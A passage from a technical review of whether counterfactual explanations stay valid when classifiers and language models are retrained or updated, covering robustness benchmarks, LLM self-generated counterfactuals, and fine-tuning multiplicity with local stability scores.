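| Bounded perturbation | Moved the weights at random by up to 0.001–0.05 | 0.95% |

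Each method produced one counterfactual for each of the 3,093 selected inputs, without access to any of the changed networks. Three of the six robust methods come from work described above. RNCE is the interval certificate of Jiang and colleagues, APΔS is the sampling version by Marzari and colleagues, and BetaRCE tests candidates on a group of retrained models. ROAR-LIME approximates the classifier around the input with a linear model and protects against the worst change to that approximation within a set bound. RBR protects against shifts in the data distribution. RobX moves a counterfactual towards a training record around which the current model's confidence is consistently high, and Kostrzewa and Zięba ran it with a "balanced" and a stricter "robust-first" threshold. The two baselines were Wachter and colleagues' search and a nearest-neighbour method, which returns a similar training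 record with the desired decision.

#### Four ways to count success

A method can report a high survival rate because it returned nothing in the difficult cases, so the benchmark uses four measures:

- **Coverage** is the share of requests for which the method returns a usable candidate that differs from the original input.
- **Base validity** is the share of returned candidates that produce the stated decision on the base network.
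- **Empirical robustness** is the survival rate. It includes only counterfactuals that were valid on the base network, and averages their success over the 25 changed networks of a given kind.
- **End-to-end robustness** is the product of the other three. It is the share of all requests that yield a counterfactual that works at first and still works after the change.

For ROAR-LIME on Wine Quality, coverage was 100%, base validity 72.8% and survival 93.1%, so end-to-end robustness was 67.8%. The nearest-neighbour baseline had a lower survival rate, 82.0%, but all its counterfactuals were valid before the update, so its end-to-end robustness was higher. Bad advice is equally useless to an applicant whether it failed before the update or because of it, but a lender needs to know which, because it can check base validity before giving anyone the advice.

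This distinction also helps to interpret the April 2026 paper by Kostrzewa and colleagues, which cites comparisons showing poor robustness for ROAR and RBR. RBR also did poorly in the September benchmark, with survival rates between 67% and 82%. But ROAR-LIME's survival rate was at least 92.7% on every dataset, and its main weakness was base validity.

#### Survival depends on the change

Survival rates varied most for APΔS. On Breast Cancer, 94% of its counterfactuals survived bounded perturbations of the weights, but only 16% survived a change of architecture and 11% a new initialization. Survival for the Wachter search fell from 96% under bounded perturbations to 50% under a new initialization. RBR's survival rate ranged from 98% under bounded perturbations to 62% under bootstrap retraining.

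These results don't contradict the certificates, which covered random weight changes of the size seen in small incremental updates, not retraining from scratch. APΔS had certified about 86% of the requested Breast Cancer counterfactuals against such changes. Kostrzewa and Zięba also used independently initialized networks to set the permitted weight change. This raised the limit from about 0.01 to more than 0.6 on Breast Cancer and Diabetes, and APΔS found no counterfactuals for the few inputs they tried. A certificate wide enough to cover independently trained networks may therefore be impossible to satisfy.

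The rate at which retrained networks changed their predictions was also a poor guide to how many counterfactuals would survive. Retraining from a new initialization changed fewer than one in twenty predictions on test records, averaged over the datasets, but it invalidated nearly nine in ten of APΔS's counterfactuals on Breast Cancer. Most test records are probably far from the decision boundary, while APΔS puts its counterfactuals close to it. Breast Cancer may be an extreme case because the base networks classify about 97% of its test records correctly. If the two classes are well separated, retrained networks can put the boundary in different parts of the gap between them and still agree on almost every patient, but counterfactuals in that gap will often fail.

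The table below gives survival averaged over all eight kinds of change. Distance is the average change per feature, measured in median absolute deviations (a typical distance from the feature's median).

| Method | Breast Cancer: survival | Distance | HELOC: survival | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APΔS | 58.5% | 0.69 | 94.7% | 0.36 |
| Wachter search | 67.8% | 1.16 | 52.1% | 0.44 |
| RBR | 77.1% | 1.10 | 66.8% | 0.49 |
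| ROAR-LIME | 94.9% | 1.23 | 92.7% | 0.48 |
| Nearest neighbour | 94.8% | 1.55 | 83.1% | 0.86 |
| BetaRCE | 97.0% | 1.86 | 97.8% | 0.92 |
| RNCE | 98.5% | 1.57 | 99.2% | 0.95 |
| RobX, balanced | 99.9% | 1.92 | 100.0% | 0.96 |
| RobX, robust-first | 100.0% | 2.62 | 100.0% | 1.37 |

Some methods held up under every kind of change. Across all combinations of dataset and change, BetaRCE stayed above 91%, RNCE at or above 95%, and both RobX settings at or above 99.4%. RNCE's result exceeds its certified guarantee, which covers only weight changes of up to 0.005. Kostrzewa and Zięba attribute this to their retraining procedures and warn that other procedures could invalidate many of the same counterfactuals.

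RobX's counterfactuals are stable, but they lie farther from the original input. On HELOC, its balanced setting required changes more than twice as large as those from the Wachter search. The robust-first setting increased the distance by another 43% but barely improved survival, which was already near 100%. A lender using the robust-first setting would therefore ask applicants for extra effort with almost no added benefit.

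The HELOC results also support Black and colleagues' point about distance. Nearest-neighbour counterfactuals were more than twice as far from the original inputs as those from APΔS, but 17% of them failed, compared with about 5% for APΔS. A real record with the desired decision may still be close to the decision boundary, and the nearest-neighbour method doesn't check for this.

RobX does check stability, but it needs a threshold for how stable a counterfactual must be. Kostrzewa and colleagues object that users have to tune this threshold for each dataset, and that the score cannot be read as a probability of survival. They also note that RobX assumes a well-calibrated model, meaning one whose stated probabilities match how often it is right. The September benchmark set the thresholds from the scores of training records with the favourable label, using the median for the balanced setting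 and the 90th percentile for robust-first. This avoids tuning by hand, but the thresholds still differ widely between datasets. The balanced threshold was about 0.99 on Breast Cancer and 0.74 on HELOC, so a score that passes on HELOC could fail on Breast Cancer.

### A new classifier on the same text encoder

The experiments described so far used rows of numbers. *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (Gemou, Gamba and colleagues, 2026) includes text, though its experiments test something slightly different from survival. They use pretrained encoders, networks that convert an input into a list of numbers called an embedding. A much smaller classifier head then turns the embedding into a decision. A company that sorts documents this way can keep the encoder and retrain only the head, which takes little computation.

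One experiment trained several heads to classify IMDb film reviews as positive or negative, using the same encoder and training data but different random starting weights. For each head, a search moved every review's embedding towards the other decision, within a fixed distance and number of steps. The experiment then measured the share of reviews for which the decision changed.

With the BERT encoder, all heads had the same accuracy to two decimal places, but the success rate of the search varied by 33 percentage points. The success rate varied by 19 points for DistilBERT and 10 for RoBERTa, while accuracy varied by about one point for each. Across all the encoders tested, including image encoders, the success rate varied by 6 to 59 points, depending on the encoder. Accuracy usually varied by three points or less, although it varied by 14 in one set of chest X-ray classifiers.

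Gemou and colleagues conclude that retraining the head can change which counterfactuals appear feasible without changing accuracy much. They also tested increasing the weight decay, which penalizes large weights in the head. This shifted the average distance from the embeddings to the boundary, and the search succeeded less often when that distance was larger.

However, they repeated the search for each head, so the 33-point gap doesn't measure how many counterfactuals from one head fail on another. If the search can change 80% of reviews with one head and only 47% with another, the counterfactuals found with the first might all work on the second, or many might fail. To measure that, they would have had to run the edited embeddings from one head on the others. The search may also account for part of the variation. Its step size is proportional to the size of the head's weights, so with smaller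 weights it may run out of steps before reaching the boundary, even if the boundary is in exactly the same place.

The experiment edits embeddings rather than texts, and an embedding halfway between two reviews may not correspond to anything a person could write. Gemou and colleagues say that a change of decision there doesn't guarantee a plausible change to the input. BERT and its relatives are also language models only in a broad sense, and in this experiment they supply embeddings to a separate classifier instead of writing an answer.

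### What carries over to large language models

The difference between prediction disagreement and survival should also apply to language models, because it depends on where counterfactuals lie, not on how the model works. If a new language model agrees with the old one on 97% of ordinary loan applications, the 3% disagreement rate is a poor guide to how often the two will disagree on applications that someone edited until they only just passed. The four measures can also be used unchanged, since they require only the models' decisions.

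The survival rates are much harder to transfer to language models because of the difference in size. The networks in Kostrzewa and Zięba's benchmark have roughly 1,400 to 2,100 parameters, while Llama 3.3 70B, the model in Mayne and colleagues' income test, has about 70 billion. A larger model might vary less between training runs because it learns from far more data, or vary more in the regions its data don't cover. The benchmark used base networks of a single size, so it doesn't show whether survival rates rise or fall as models grow.

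The stable methods are harder to apply to free text. RobX and the nearest-neighbour baseline need training records that already received the desired decision. A lender that rents a language model has no access to its training data, though it could use past applications that the model approved. RobX also moves a counterfactual gradually towards such a record. An income can move through many usable values between 42,000 and 52,000, but two letters explaining a missed payment have no obvious halfway point. Distance is also hard to measure, because the number of changed words is a poor guide to the effort an edit would take.

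The experiments differ most from language model updates in what the update changes. Kostrzewa and Zięba changed one thing at a time and trained every replacement network for the same task, on the same or closely related records. Even when they changed the architecture, they only altered the width and depth of a small network. A new generation of a language model can have a different architecture, training data and intended behaviour all at once. RobX's 99.4% is therefore a poor forecast for such a replacement, and is more relevant to a lender that retrains its own small classifier on slightly different records.

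## Tests on a single version: how good language-model counterfactuals are before any update

A survival rate means little unless we also know the base validity. The search methods in the retraining experiments could query a classifier repeatedly until they found a valid input. People who use a language model often just ask the model what would have changed its answer. The model can reply without testing anything, so its reply, called a self-generated counterfactual, may be wrong even before any update.

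### Asking the model what would have changed its decision

Mayne and colleagues tested self-generated counterfactuals on the income task described earlier and on two others, which asked whether a house costs over $1.5 million and whether a patient has heart disease. For each task, they asked each model about every possible input before requesting any counterfactuals. The seven models included Llama 3.3 70B, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3.

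After each prediction, they asked the model to revise the input so that it would have given the other answer. They checked the revision against the table of predictions, which already contained the model's answer for that input from a separate conversation.

They made the request in two forms, first asking only for a revision that would change the answer, and then asking for the smallest such revision and explaining how they would measure its size. To measure it, they divided the change in each feature by that feature's full range and averaged the results over all features, which gives a distance from 0 to 1. The table gives averages over the seven models. Excess distance is how much farther a counterfactual is from the original input than the nearest valid one, and it is calculated only for valid counterfactuals.

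| Task | Plain request: valid | Excess distance | Smallest edit requested: valid | Excess distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97% | 0.127 | 36% | 0.019 |
| House prices | 96% | 0.363 | 20% | 0.026 |
| Heart disease | 98% | 0.357 | 27% | 0.021 |

With the plain request, nearly all the counterfactuals were valid, but they changed the input much more than necessary. In the income task, an excess distance of 0.127 is equivalent to 20 unnecessary years of age, or about six unnecessary steps on a 24-step education scale. When o3 had to raise a house's price above $1.5 million, in 46% of cases it chose the largest house the task allowed, which had 10,000 square feet and four floors. That answer is valid, but it reveals almost nothing about where the model's prediction crosses $1.5 million.

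When the models tried to make the smallest edit, it was usually too small to change the prediction. They found an exact minimal counterfactual in 14.9% of cases, compared with 2.9% when given the plain request. The highest validity was 67%, by Claude Sonnet 3.7 on income, but the same model reached only 18% on house prices. Mayne and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its performance on this task. All seven models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may do better.

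Trouble measuring distance explains little of the models' difficulty. In a separate test, the reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, picked the nearest of four inputs at least 98% of the time, but this did not make their counterfactuals any better. An unsteady boundary cannot explain the failures either, since most of the invalid counterfactuals failed under all 50 wordings of the question. A more likely cause is that the models did not try to predict their own answers. In 30 reasoning traces from a DeepSeek-R1 model, Mayne and colleagues found no explicit attempt to do so, and the model often wrote as if another system were making the decision. When they told it to predict its own answer for at least five candidate edits before choosing one, validity on house prices rose only from 21% to 23%.

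### What this implies for margins

Mayne and colleagues recorded the models' decisions but not their log-odds, so the margins of these counterfactuals are unknown, though excess distance gives some indication of them. In the house-price task, more space and more rooms should both push the model towards a higher price, so the largest possible house probably has a wide margin. Margins are less clear in the income task, because a model's answer may not rise steadily with age.

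The valid counterfactuals from the smallest-edit request lie very close to the nearest valid input, where the margin is probably small and a slight shift in the decision boundary could make them invalid. They are also an unusual sample, drawn mostly from borderline cases, because a small edit tends to cross the boundary only if the original input was already near it. In such cases an update may well change the decision on the original input too, and the applicant would no longer need the advice.

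A survival study can therefore get very different results depending on how researchers ask for counterfactuals. In an invented example, 95% of the valid income counterfactuals from the plain request survive an update, compared with 70% of those from the smallest-edit request. Multiplying these rates by base validity, as Kostrzewa and Zięba do for their end-to-end measure, gives 92% and 25%. Most of the gap comes from counterfactuals that never worked on the old version. The higher figure is also largely due to overshooting, so it would be poor evidence that the model's boundary had stayed in place.

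### Why the re-test needs a fresh context

Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, measured how much the earlier conversation affects the re-test. They asked seven open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, for counterfactuals on six datasets. They tested each counterfactual twice, once in a fresh context and once with the original answer and the request for a counterfactual still in the context. The table gives their results for Llama 3.3 70B.

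| Dataset | Valid in a fresh context | Valid with the earlier conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Decision scenarios (loans, medical treatment and others) | 90% | 77% |
| Income from census records | 67% | 99% |
| Financial tweets | 88% | 71% |
| Film reviews | 94% | 86% |
| Relationship between two sentences | 87% | 69% |
| Maths word problems | 13% | 61% |

The effect was largest on the maths problems. Across the seven models, 0% to 13% of the maths counterfactuals were valid in a fresh context, and 17% to 86% were valid when the model could still see the conversation. In one problem, a Llama model correctly calculated the final weight of a box of sweets as 16 pounds. Asked to revise the problem so that the answer became 25, it changed the starting weight from 2 pounds to 3. The correct answer to the revised problem is 22, and the model answered 26 in a fresh context. A model that can see the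 conversation can repeat the 25 it has just read, which probably accounts for much of the increase.

The conversation lowered validity on four of the datasets in the table, so no simple correction would remove its effect. If someone tests the old version in the original conversation and the new version in a fresh one, the difference in results may be unrelated to the update.

The maths problems are also hard for reasons unrelated to explanation. The revised problem had to produce one particular number, and the models had to answer without showing any working, so many failures may be arithmetic errors. On the 70 decision scenarios, which come from Tamkin and colleagues' study of discrimination, five of the seven models had a validity of 84% or more in a fresh context.

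Dehghanighobadi and colleagues also asked the models to identify the parts of the text that had caused the decision and then change only those. On the decision scenarios, this lowered validity for all seven models. For Llama 3.3 70B, validity fell from 90% to 47%, while the average valid edit shrank from 30% of the text to 11%. This resembles the trade-off that Mayne and colleagues found, although the method did not reliably produce smaller edits on the other datasets.

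Both studies tested income prediction, but their results differ considerably for some of the same models. A DeepSeek-R1 model with 32 billion parameters produced valid counterfactuals 89% of the time in Mayne and colleagues' test and 34% of the time in this one. Llama 3.3 70B scored 100% in the first test and 67% in the second, while Gemma 2 27B scored near 100% in both. The gap may arise because Mayne and colleagues gave the models only age and education and listed the permitted values, while the census records also included details such as occupation. Base validity measured on one task therefore doesn't reliably predict base validity on another, even for the same model and question.

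### Counterfactuals for outputs that vary

If a service samples its answers, a single run can't establish that a counterfactual is valid. In *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) therefore run each prompt several times and use a classifier to score each output for some characteristic, such as negative sentiment. They combine the scores into one number, such as the average or the share of outputs with the characteristic, and the user chooses a threshold. A counterfactual explanation is a set of words or sentences in the prompt that moves this number across the threshold when masked. The set must also be irreducible, meaning that masking only part of it is not enough.

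One of their prompts was "Create a horrible short story about a dog". Over 100 runs, GPT-2 wrote mostly negative stories and some positive ones. Removing "horrible" raised the average sentiment above zero, so the word explains the negative average. But many of the stories were still negative, so the same edit would fail if the user required almost no negative stories. A lender also has to choose a standard. An edit that raises approvals from 30 to 60 in 100 runs is valid if the standard is a majority, but not if it is 95 in 100. The lender has to keep the same standard when testing the next version.

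This method searches for explanations instead of asking the model for them, and it keeps only sets that crossed the threshold when tested. Every explanation it returns is therefore valid on the runs that selected it, but it may not be valid on a new batch. Goethals and colleagues used only ten runs per candidate in most of their experiments. For example, they asked two small models to write articles from the headline "RFK Jr. challenges Trump to debate after 'Democrat plant' accusation". A classifier labelled eight in ten articles from each model as right-leaning, and the threshold was five in ten. Masking "RFK" was enough for LLaMA because it reduced the number of right-leaning articles to three.

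Chance alone can produce results like this. If the true rate is 60%, about one batch in six will have eight or more right-leaning articles. Even if masking a word has no effect, the count after masking will fall below five in 17% of batches. The headline has ten words, so a search that tries each of them would return one or two false explanations on average. Some of the recorded effects are too large for this explanation. With the other model, OLMo, masking "Trump" reduced the count to zero in ten, and masking "to" reduced it to one. The result for "to" is probably not chance, but it may be due to the odd text that a row of underscores creates rather than to the missing word.

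Better evidence comes from headlines that played no part in the search. Goethals and colleagues picked 100 such headlines rich in the 20 words that had appeared in explanations most often relative to their use. OLMo's articles for these headlines were right-leaning 49.8% of the time, compared with 38.3% for random headlines. Replacing the 20 words with synonyms reduced the rate to 31.4%. So the explanations are informative in aggregate, even if many individual ones would fail in a second batch of runs.

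### Measuring how much one part of the input matters

A threshold turns a gradual effect into a yes or no. Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, keep the size of the effect. They run a reasoning model ten times on a prompt and note its usual answer. They then remove one segment, such as a piece of evidence, and run the model ten more times. The segment's score is

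(c_orig − c_removed) / c_orig, clipped to the range 0 to 1

where c_orig is the share of the original runs that gave the usual answer and c_removed is the share that still gave it without the segment. "Clipped" means that a negative result becomes 0.

Suppose the lender's model rejects an application in eight of ten runs, but in only two of ten when the sentence about a missed payment is removed. That sentence scores (0.8 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.75, because removing it eliminates three quarters of the rejections. If the lender instead removes a sentence about the applicant's savings and rejections rise to nine in ten, the formula gives −0.125, which becomes 0. The savings sentence helped the applicant, but it gets the same score as a sentence with no effect.

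A high score does not always mean the decision has changed. With two possible answers, the majority changes only if c_removed falls below 0.5, which requires a score above 1 − 0.5/c_orig. This threshold is 0.5 if the model originally gave the same answer in every run, but only 0.29 if it did so in seven runs of ten. A score of 0.4 would therefore mean that the decision changed in the second case but not in the first.

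Clipping also makes irrelevant segments look slightly relevant. Suppose the true rejection rate is 80% with or without a sentence, and eight of the ten original runs gave a rejection. The sentence still scores about 0.06 on average, because chance falls in the number of rejections add to the score, while chance rises are set to zero. Levy and colleagues reduce the noise by keeping only prompts on which at least 70% of the original runs agree. This is sensible for their purpose, but it excludes inputs near a tie, such as minimal counterfactuals.

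Since twenty runs for one segment take a lot of computation, Levy and colleagues trained a copy of the model to predict the scores from a single run and its written reasoning. For Qwen3.5-2B, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the measured scores, where 1 would be a perfect ranking and 0 no relationship. Claude Opus 4.6, given the same reasoning but no such training, reached 0.52. These predictions could help a lender choose which parts of an application to edit first. But the training labels come from one version of the model, and the predictor was tested on new datasets, not on a later version.

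### Clinical cases and another meaning of "fragility"

In *Beyond Accuracy* (September 2026), Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi applied a stricter standard of validity to medical questions. They gave six models 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. For each question, they picked a different answer option as the target and asked the model to make the smallest realistic change to the case that would make the target correct. The model then answered the rewritten question. An attempt counted as valid only if the model chose the target and the change was both plausible and limited in scope.

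Of the 900 attempts, 228 (25.3%) were valid. In one valid attempt, a 50 kg patient needed a loading dose of 1,500 units of heparin, and the target was 3,000. MedGemma 27B, a medical model, changed the weight to 100 kg, which doubles the dose. In a failed attempt, GPT-4o mini had to change which biopsy finding was most specific to a patient's bowel disease. It changed the patient from a man to a woman, but its answer stayed the same.

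Of the 672 invalid attempts, 385 failed this way, with the edit leaving the answer unchanged. Another 104 were circular, because the model restated the target answer without changing the clinical facts, and 8 were unreadable. The remaining 175 changed the answer but altered too much of the case. These would count as valid under the looser definition used so far, which only requires a counterfactual to produce the stated decision, and the validity rate would rise to about 45%.

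MedGemma had the highest rate of valid counterfactuals, 63.3%, and the highest accuracy on the original questions, 87.1%. Otherwise, accuracy predicted the rate of valid counterfactuals poorly. A DeepSeek-R1 model answered 81.6% of the questions correctly but produced valid counterfactuals in only 10% of its attempts.

No clinician checked any of this. GPT-4o mini judged the plausibility of 837 attempts and MedGemma judged the other 63, and both were among the six models under test. GPT-4o mini must have judged at least 87 of its own 150 attempts. The study recorded no failures for implausibility, which suggests the judges were lenient. The models answered at a temperature of 0.7, so some answers could have changed, or failed to change, by chance.

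Purkayastha and colleagues call a model's inability to construct a valid edit "counterfactual fragility". This is a failure of base validity and is unrelated to fragility as defined earlier, which is the probability that a valid counterfactual will fail after a specified update. They tested no updates, so their 25.3% doesn't measure how many clinical counterfactuals survive a model change. MedGemma's valid counterfactuals could all fail on its next version, while the few from the DeepSeek model all survive an update.

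They do recommend repeating the evaluation whenever the model, the prompt or the settings change. That would measure how well the new version constructs its own counterfactuals. To find out whether the old counterfactuals still hold, a hospital would have to keep the rewritten cases and test them on the new version.

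## Repeated fine-tuning of one language model, and a stability score that predicts disagreement

A lender can't test a counterfactual on a model that doesn't exist yet, so researchers have looked for signs in the current model's behaviour that a decision is likely to change after an update. The most direct test of this idea on language models involves fine-tuning one model many times and recording where the resulting models disagree.

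### Forty fine-tunings of the same model

In *Quantifying Prediction Consistency Under Fine-Tuning Multiplicity in Tabular LLMs*, Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025) turned rows of data into sentences such as "The age is 42" and fine-tuned language models to classify them. They used six datasets, including German Credit, which labels 1,000 bank customers as good or bad risks. Most of their results are for T0, a model from 2021, and they repeated much of the work with FLAN-T5. For each dataset they fine-tuned 40 models on 64, 128 or 512 examples, changing only the random seed. They treated models as equally good if their error rates were within two percentage points of a reference model's.

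These models often gave different answers to the same input, which Hamman and colleagues call fine-tuning multiplicity. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) describes multiplicity more generally as arbitrariness across a set of "good models", meaning models a developer would likely deploy.

The measured rate of disagreement depends on the metric. On T0, at least two of the 40 models gave conflicting answers for 6% to 29% of inputs, depending on the dataset and the number of examples. On FLAN-T5, the figure reached 35.5%. But an input counts as conflicting even if only one of the 40 models differs from the rest. A lender that replaces one model with another cares more about pairwise disagreement, the share of inputs on which two models differ, averaged over all pairs. This was only 2% to 11% on T0. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*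 (2026) similarly warns that multiplicity may be far less severe than a worst-case analysis suggests.

Some of the T0 figures contradict each other. When 40 models choose between two answers, at most about 51% of the pairs can disagree on any one input, when the models split 20 to 20. Average pairwise disagreement therefore can't be much more than half the share of inputs with any conflict. But for the Adult census records with 64 examples, the paper reports pairwise disagreement of 7% and conflicts on only 10% of inputs. The FLAN-T5 figures stay within the limit and are probably more reliable. They show conflicts on 9% to 35.5% of inputs and pairwise disagreement of 3% to 13%.

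To see how such conflicts arise, Hamman and colleagues fine-tuned several models on invented data with two features, so they could plot the decision surface. The models had small, irregular patches of the opposite decision inside regions where they should have been confident. Changing the random seed moved the patches. The researchers suggest that the patches appear because language models learn the complex structure of language, which suits them poorly to numerical tasks. A loan application differs greatly from two invented features, so the patches may be less common in practice. If they do occur, a search for the smallest edit that wins approval could easily end in one.

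Seeds still seem to matter in newer models, although the evidence concerns average scores rather than individual decisions. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a model with 35 billion parameters and found that accuracy varied more between seeds than with any change to the data or training recipe. However, the model's reasoning language did not vary across three seeds. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) trained five copies of each model and found that the harmfulness score of one small Llama model ranged from 0.73 to 0.82.

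Disagreement may still shrink in larger models. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, studied models trained from scratch with different seeds. Late in training, the larger models' predictions became more alike again, but the smaller models' predictions did not. Fine-tuning on 64 examples adds more randomness, so this result doesn't show that large fine-tuned models will agree.

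### Scoring a counterfactual by its neighbours

The score that Hamman and colleagues tested on their 40 models developed from RobX, one of the most reliable methods in the benchmark of small classifiers. Dutta, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Tree-Based Ensembles*, designed RobX for classifiers that add up the outputs of many decision trees. The output of such a classifier moves in jumps, so the model can be confident at x' and much less confident right beside it. RobX draws 1,000 random points around x', runs the classifier on each, and computes

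stability = mean probability of the desired decision − standard deviation of that probability

The mean raises the stability score when the model is confident throughout the neighbourhood. The standard deviation lowers the score when a neighbourhood mixes very high and very low values, because its mean can still be fairly high. A counterfactual passes if its stability is at least a threshold τ.

Dutta and colleagues prove that a passing counterfactual taken from the dataset fails on the new model with probability at most V²/(V² + (τ − 0.5)²), where V is an upper limit on the standard deviation of the new models' outputs at x'. With V = 0.1 and τ = 0.8, the probability of failure is at most 10%. This bound has the same form as Cantelli's inequality, which appeared earlier for log-odds. However, the proof assumes that the new model's expected output at x' is higher than the stability score,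 which is close to assuming that the score works.

Dutta and colleagues also tried requiring the model to be more confident at x'. On the HELOC credit data, they retrained the model on a different half of the records, and only 29.5% of the counterfactuals from one search method survived. When the search had to reach a probability of 0.7 instead of 0.5, 92.2% survived. With RobX, 100% survived, but its edits were about two and a half times as large as those from the 0.7 search. They prefer RobX mainly because the high-confidence counterfactuals looked less like real applicants, and because the high-confidence search was slow and sometimes found nothing. These results make plain confidence a strong baseline for any stability score.

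*Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees*, also led by Hamman, adapted the idea to neural networks in 2023. Its first version of the score replaces the standard deviation with γ times the average distance from x' to its neighbours, where γ is a Lipschitz constant that limits how fast the output of any of the possible models can change as the input changes. The paper's guarantee for "naturally-occurring" updates, which leave the model's predictions unchanged on average, applies to this version.

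This version is hard to use because γ is usually unknown. It can also be very strict. With 20 features and the paper's noise level of 0.1 per feature, the average neighbour is about 0.44 away. If γ is 1, the penalty is 0.44, so even an x' whose neighbours all have a probability of 1 scores only 0.56. The paper therefore replaces the penalty with the average of |m(x') − m(xᵢ)|, the difference in the model's output between x' and each neighbour. The relaxed score needs only the model's outputs, but the proof doesn't cover it.

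The same paper compared three scores on German Credit: the confidence at x', the mean confidence of its neighbours, and the full relaxed score. With a threshold of 0.8 and straight-line distance, 61.0%, 73.3% and 84.2% of the counterfactuals, respectively, survived retraining with new seeds. The full score had the highest survival rate but was also the hardest to satisfy, so its counterfactuals were farther from the original inputs, at 0.82 on average compared with 0.68 for confidence alone.

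A fairer comparison holds the distance fixed. At a distance of 0.76, survival was 71.0% with confidence alone (threshold 0.9) and 67.0% with the full score (threshold 0.7). At about 0.82, it was 84.2% with the full score and 82.7% with the neighbours' mean. Most of the apparent advantage therefore came from asking applicants for larger changes.

### Why a new seed invalidates more than half

The 2023 results also cast doubt on the assumption that a new seed has no preferred direction. If that assumption held, at least half of all valid counterfactuals would survive, however small their margins. The smallest edits, measured by straight-line distance, survived 13.5% of the time on HELOC, 19.7% on recordings of fetal heart rate, 21.1% on Taiwanese credit and 26.6% on German Credit. Survival reached 50% only on the Adult data.

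A likely explanation is a selection effect. The search looks for the nearest input that one particular model assigns to the desired class, so it tends to find inputs where that model's probability for the class is unusually high. There is no reason to expect another model trained on the same data to give unusually high probabilities to the same inputs. The average change in probability from a new seed may well be zero at an ordinary input, but it is probably negative at an x' found by the search.

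The best argument for looking at neighbours is that x' may sit in a small patch of approval surrounded by rejections. Confidence may then be high at x' but will be low around it.

### Calculating local stability

Hamman and colleagues apply the relaxed score to language models under the name local stability. A language model first converts each token into an embedding. Adding a little random noise to the embeddings produces k neighbours of the input x, written x₁ to x_k. If f is the probability that the model gives to its preferred decision at x, local stability is

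S = mean of f(xᵢ) − mean of |f(x) − f(xᵢ)|

The calculation requires only one fine-tuned model. In the following invented example, each input has five neighbours.

| | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence, f(x) | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Neighbours, f(xᵢ) | 0.85, 0.78, 0.30, 0.82, 0.75 | 0.70, 0.74, 0.71, 0.73, 0.72 |
| Mean of the neighbours | 0.700 | 0.720 |
| Mean difference from f(x) | 0.128 | 0.012 |
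| Local stability, S | 0.572 | 0.708 |

The model is more confident about A, but B is more stable. One of A's neighbours has a probability of 0.30, so the model gives it the opposite label. That neighbour alone lowers A's stability score by 0.20.

A random sample can miss such a neighbour. If a tenth of the neighbourhood gets the opposite decision, five random neighbours all miss that region 59% of the time, and 30 all miss it 4% of the time. Hamman and colleagues used 30, the most that fitted into one pass on their hardware.

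The formula simplifies to the confidence at x minus twice the average shortfall of the neighbours, where a neighbour's shortfall is how far its probability is below f(x), or zero if it is above. A neighbour with a higher probability than x raises the mean and the penalty by the same amount, and these effects cancel. A neighbour with a lower probability reduces the mean and also raises the penalty, so its shortfall is subtracted twice. S can therefore never be higher than the confidence. For A, the average shortfall is 0.114, so S is 0.80 − 2 × 0.114 = 0.572.

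This is a problem for a striking result in the paper. Hamman and colleagues fine-tuned one model on about 100,000 hospital records to predict whether patients would be readmitted. They called a prediction confident if its probability was at least 0.75 and stable if S was at least that high. They found that 41% of the predictions were confident and stable, while 20% were confident but unstable, and concluded that high confidence alone does not ensure that a prediction is stable.

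However, they also classed 22% of the predictions as stable but not confident, which the formula rules out. The two columns may use different probabilities, for example if "confidence" was the probability of one fixed outcome instead of the predicted one. The 20% figure is doubtful until someone resolves this. Even if correct, it measures only how often the two scores fell on different sides of a threshold. Hamman and colleagues had just one model, so they could not check whether the "unstable" predictions would change under another seed.

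### How well the score predicts disagreement

The better evidence comes from the datasets with 40 models each. Hamman and colleagues computed S on one model and used Spearman's rank correlation to compare it with how much predictions varied across all 40. The table gives the results for T0 with 128 examples. "Disagreement" is pairwise disagreement, and "variance" is the variance of the predicted probability across the models. The paper reports the correlations without their signs.

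| Dataset | Disagreement: confidence | Disagreement: local stability | Variance: confidence | Variance: local stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.84 |
| Bank | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Car | 0.26 | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.93 |
| Diabetes | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| German Credit | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Heart | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.97 |

Local stability correlated more strongly than confidence with disagreement in 14 of the 18 combinations of dataset and number of examples, and with variance in 16. It did much better than confidence on Adult, Car and Heart, and about equally well on Diabetes. On German Credit, confidence was slightly better at predicting disagreement and almost equal at predicting variance. With 64 examples from that dataset, the correlations with disagreement were 0.99 for confidence and 0.95 for stability. Stability's worst result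 was on Car with 512 examples, where its correlation was 0.59, compared with 0.94 for confidence.

The paper also tests a dropout method, which randomly disables some of the model's weights to imitate other models. It usually did better than confidence and worse than stability, but it did best of the three on Car with 512 examples.

The correlations with disagreement are higher than they should be. On Adult with 128 examples, the 40 models agreed unanimously on about 90% of inputs, so these inputs tie at zero disagreement. With that many ties, a rank correlation with a score that has no ties cannot exceed about 0.52, yet the paper reports 0.96. The paper may have grouped the inputs before computing the correlation, or many of them may have exactly the same score. The correlations with variance don't have this problem, because the predicted probabilities differ at least slightly even when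 the models agree.

The FLAN-T5 results also favour stability over confidence, though the correlations are often lower. German Credit and Bank have the same four stability correlations for 64 examples, which is probably a copying error. None of the tables gives a margin of error, which matters because some results vary widely for no obvious reason. On Diabetes, for example, the correlation between confidence and disagreement was 0.38, 0.93 and then 0.23 as the number of examples increased.

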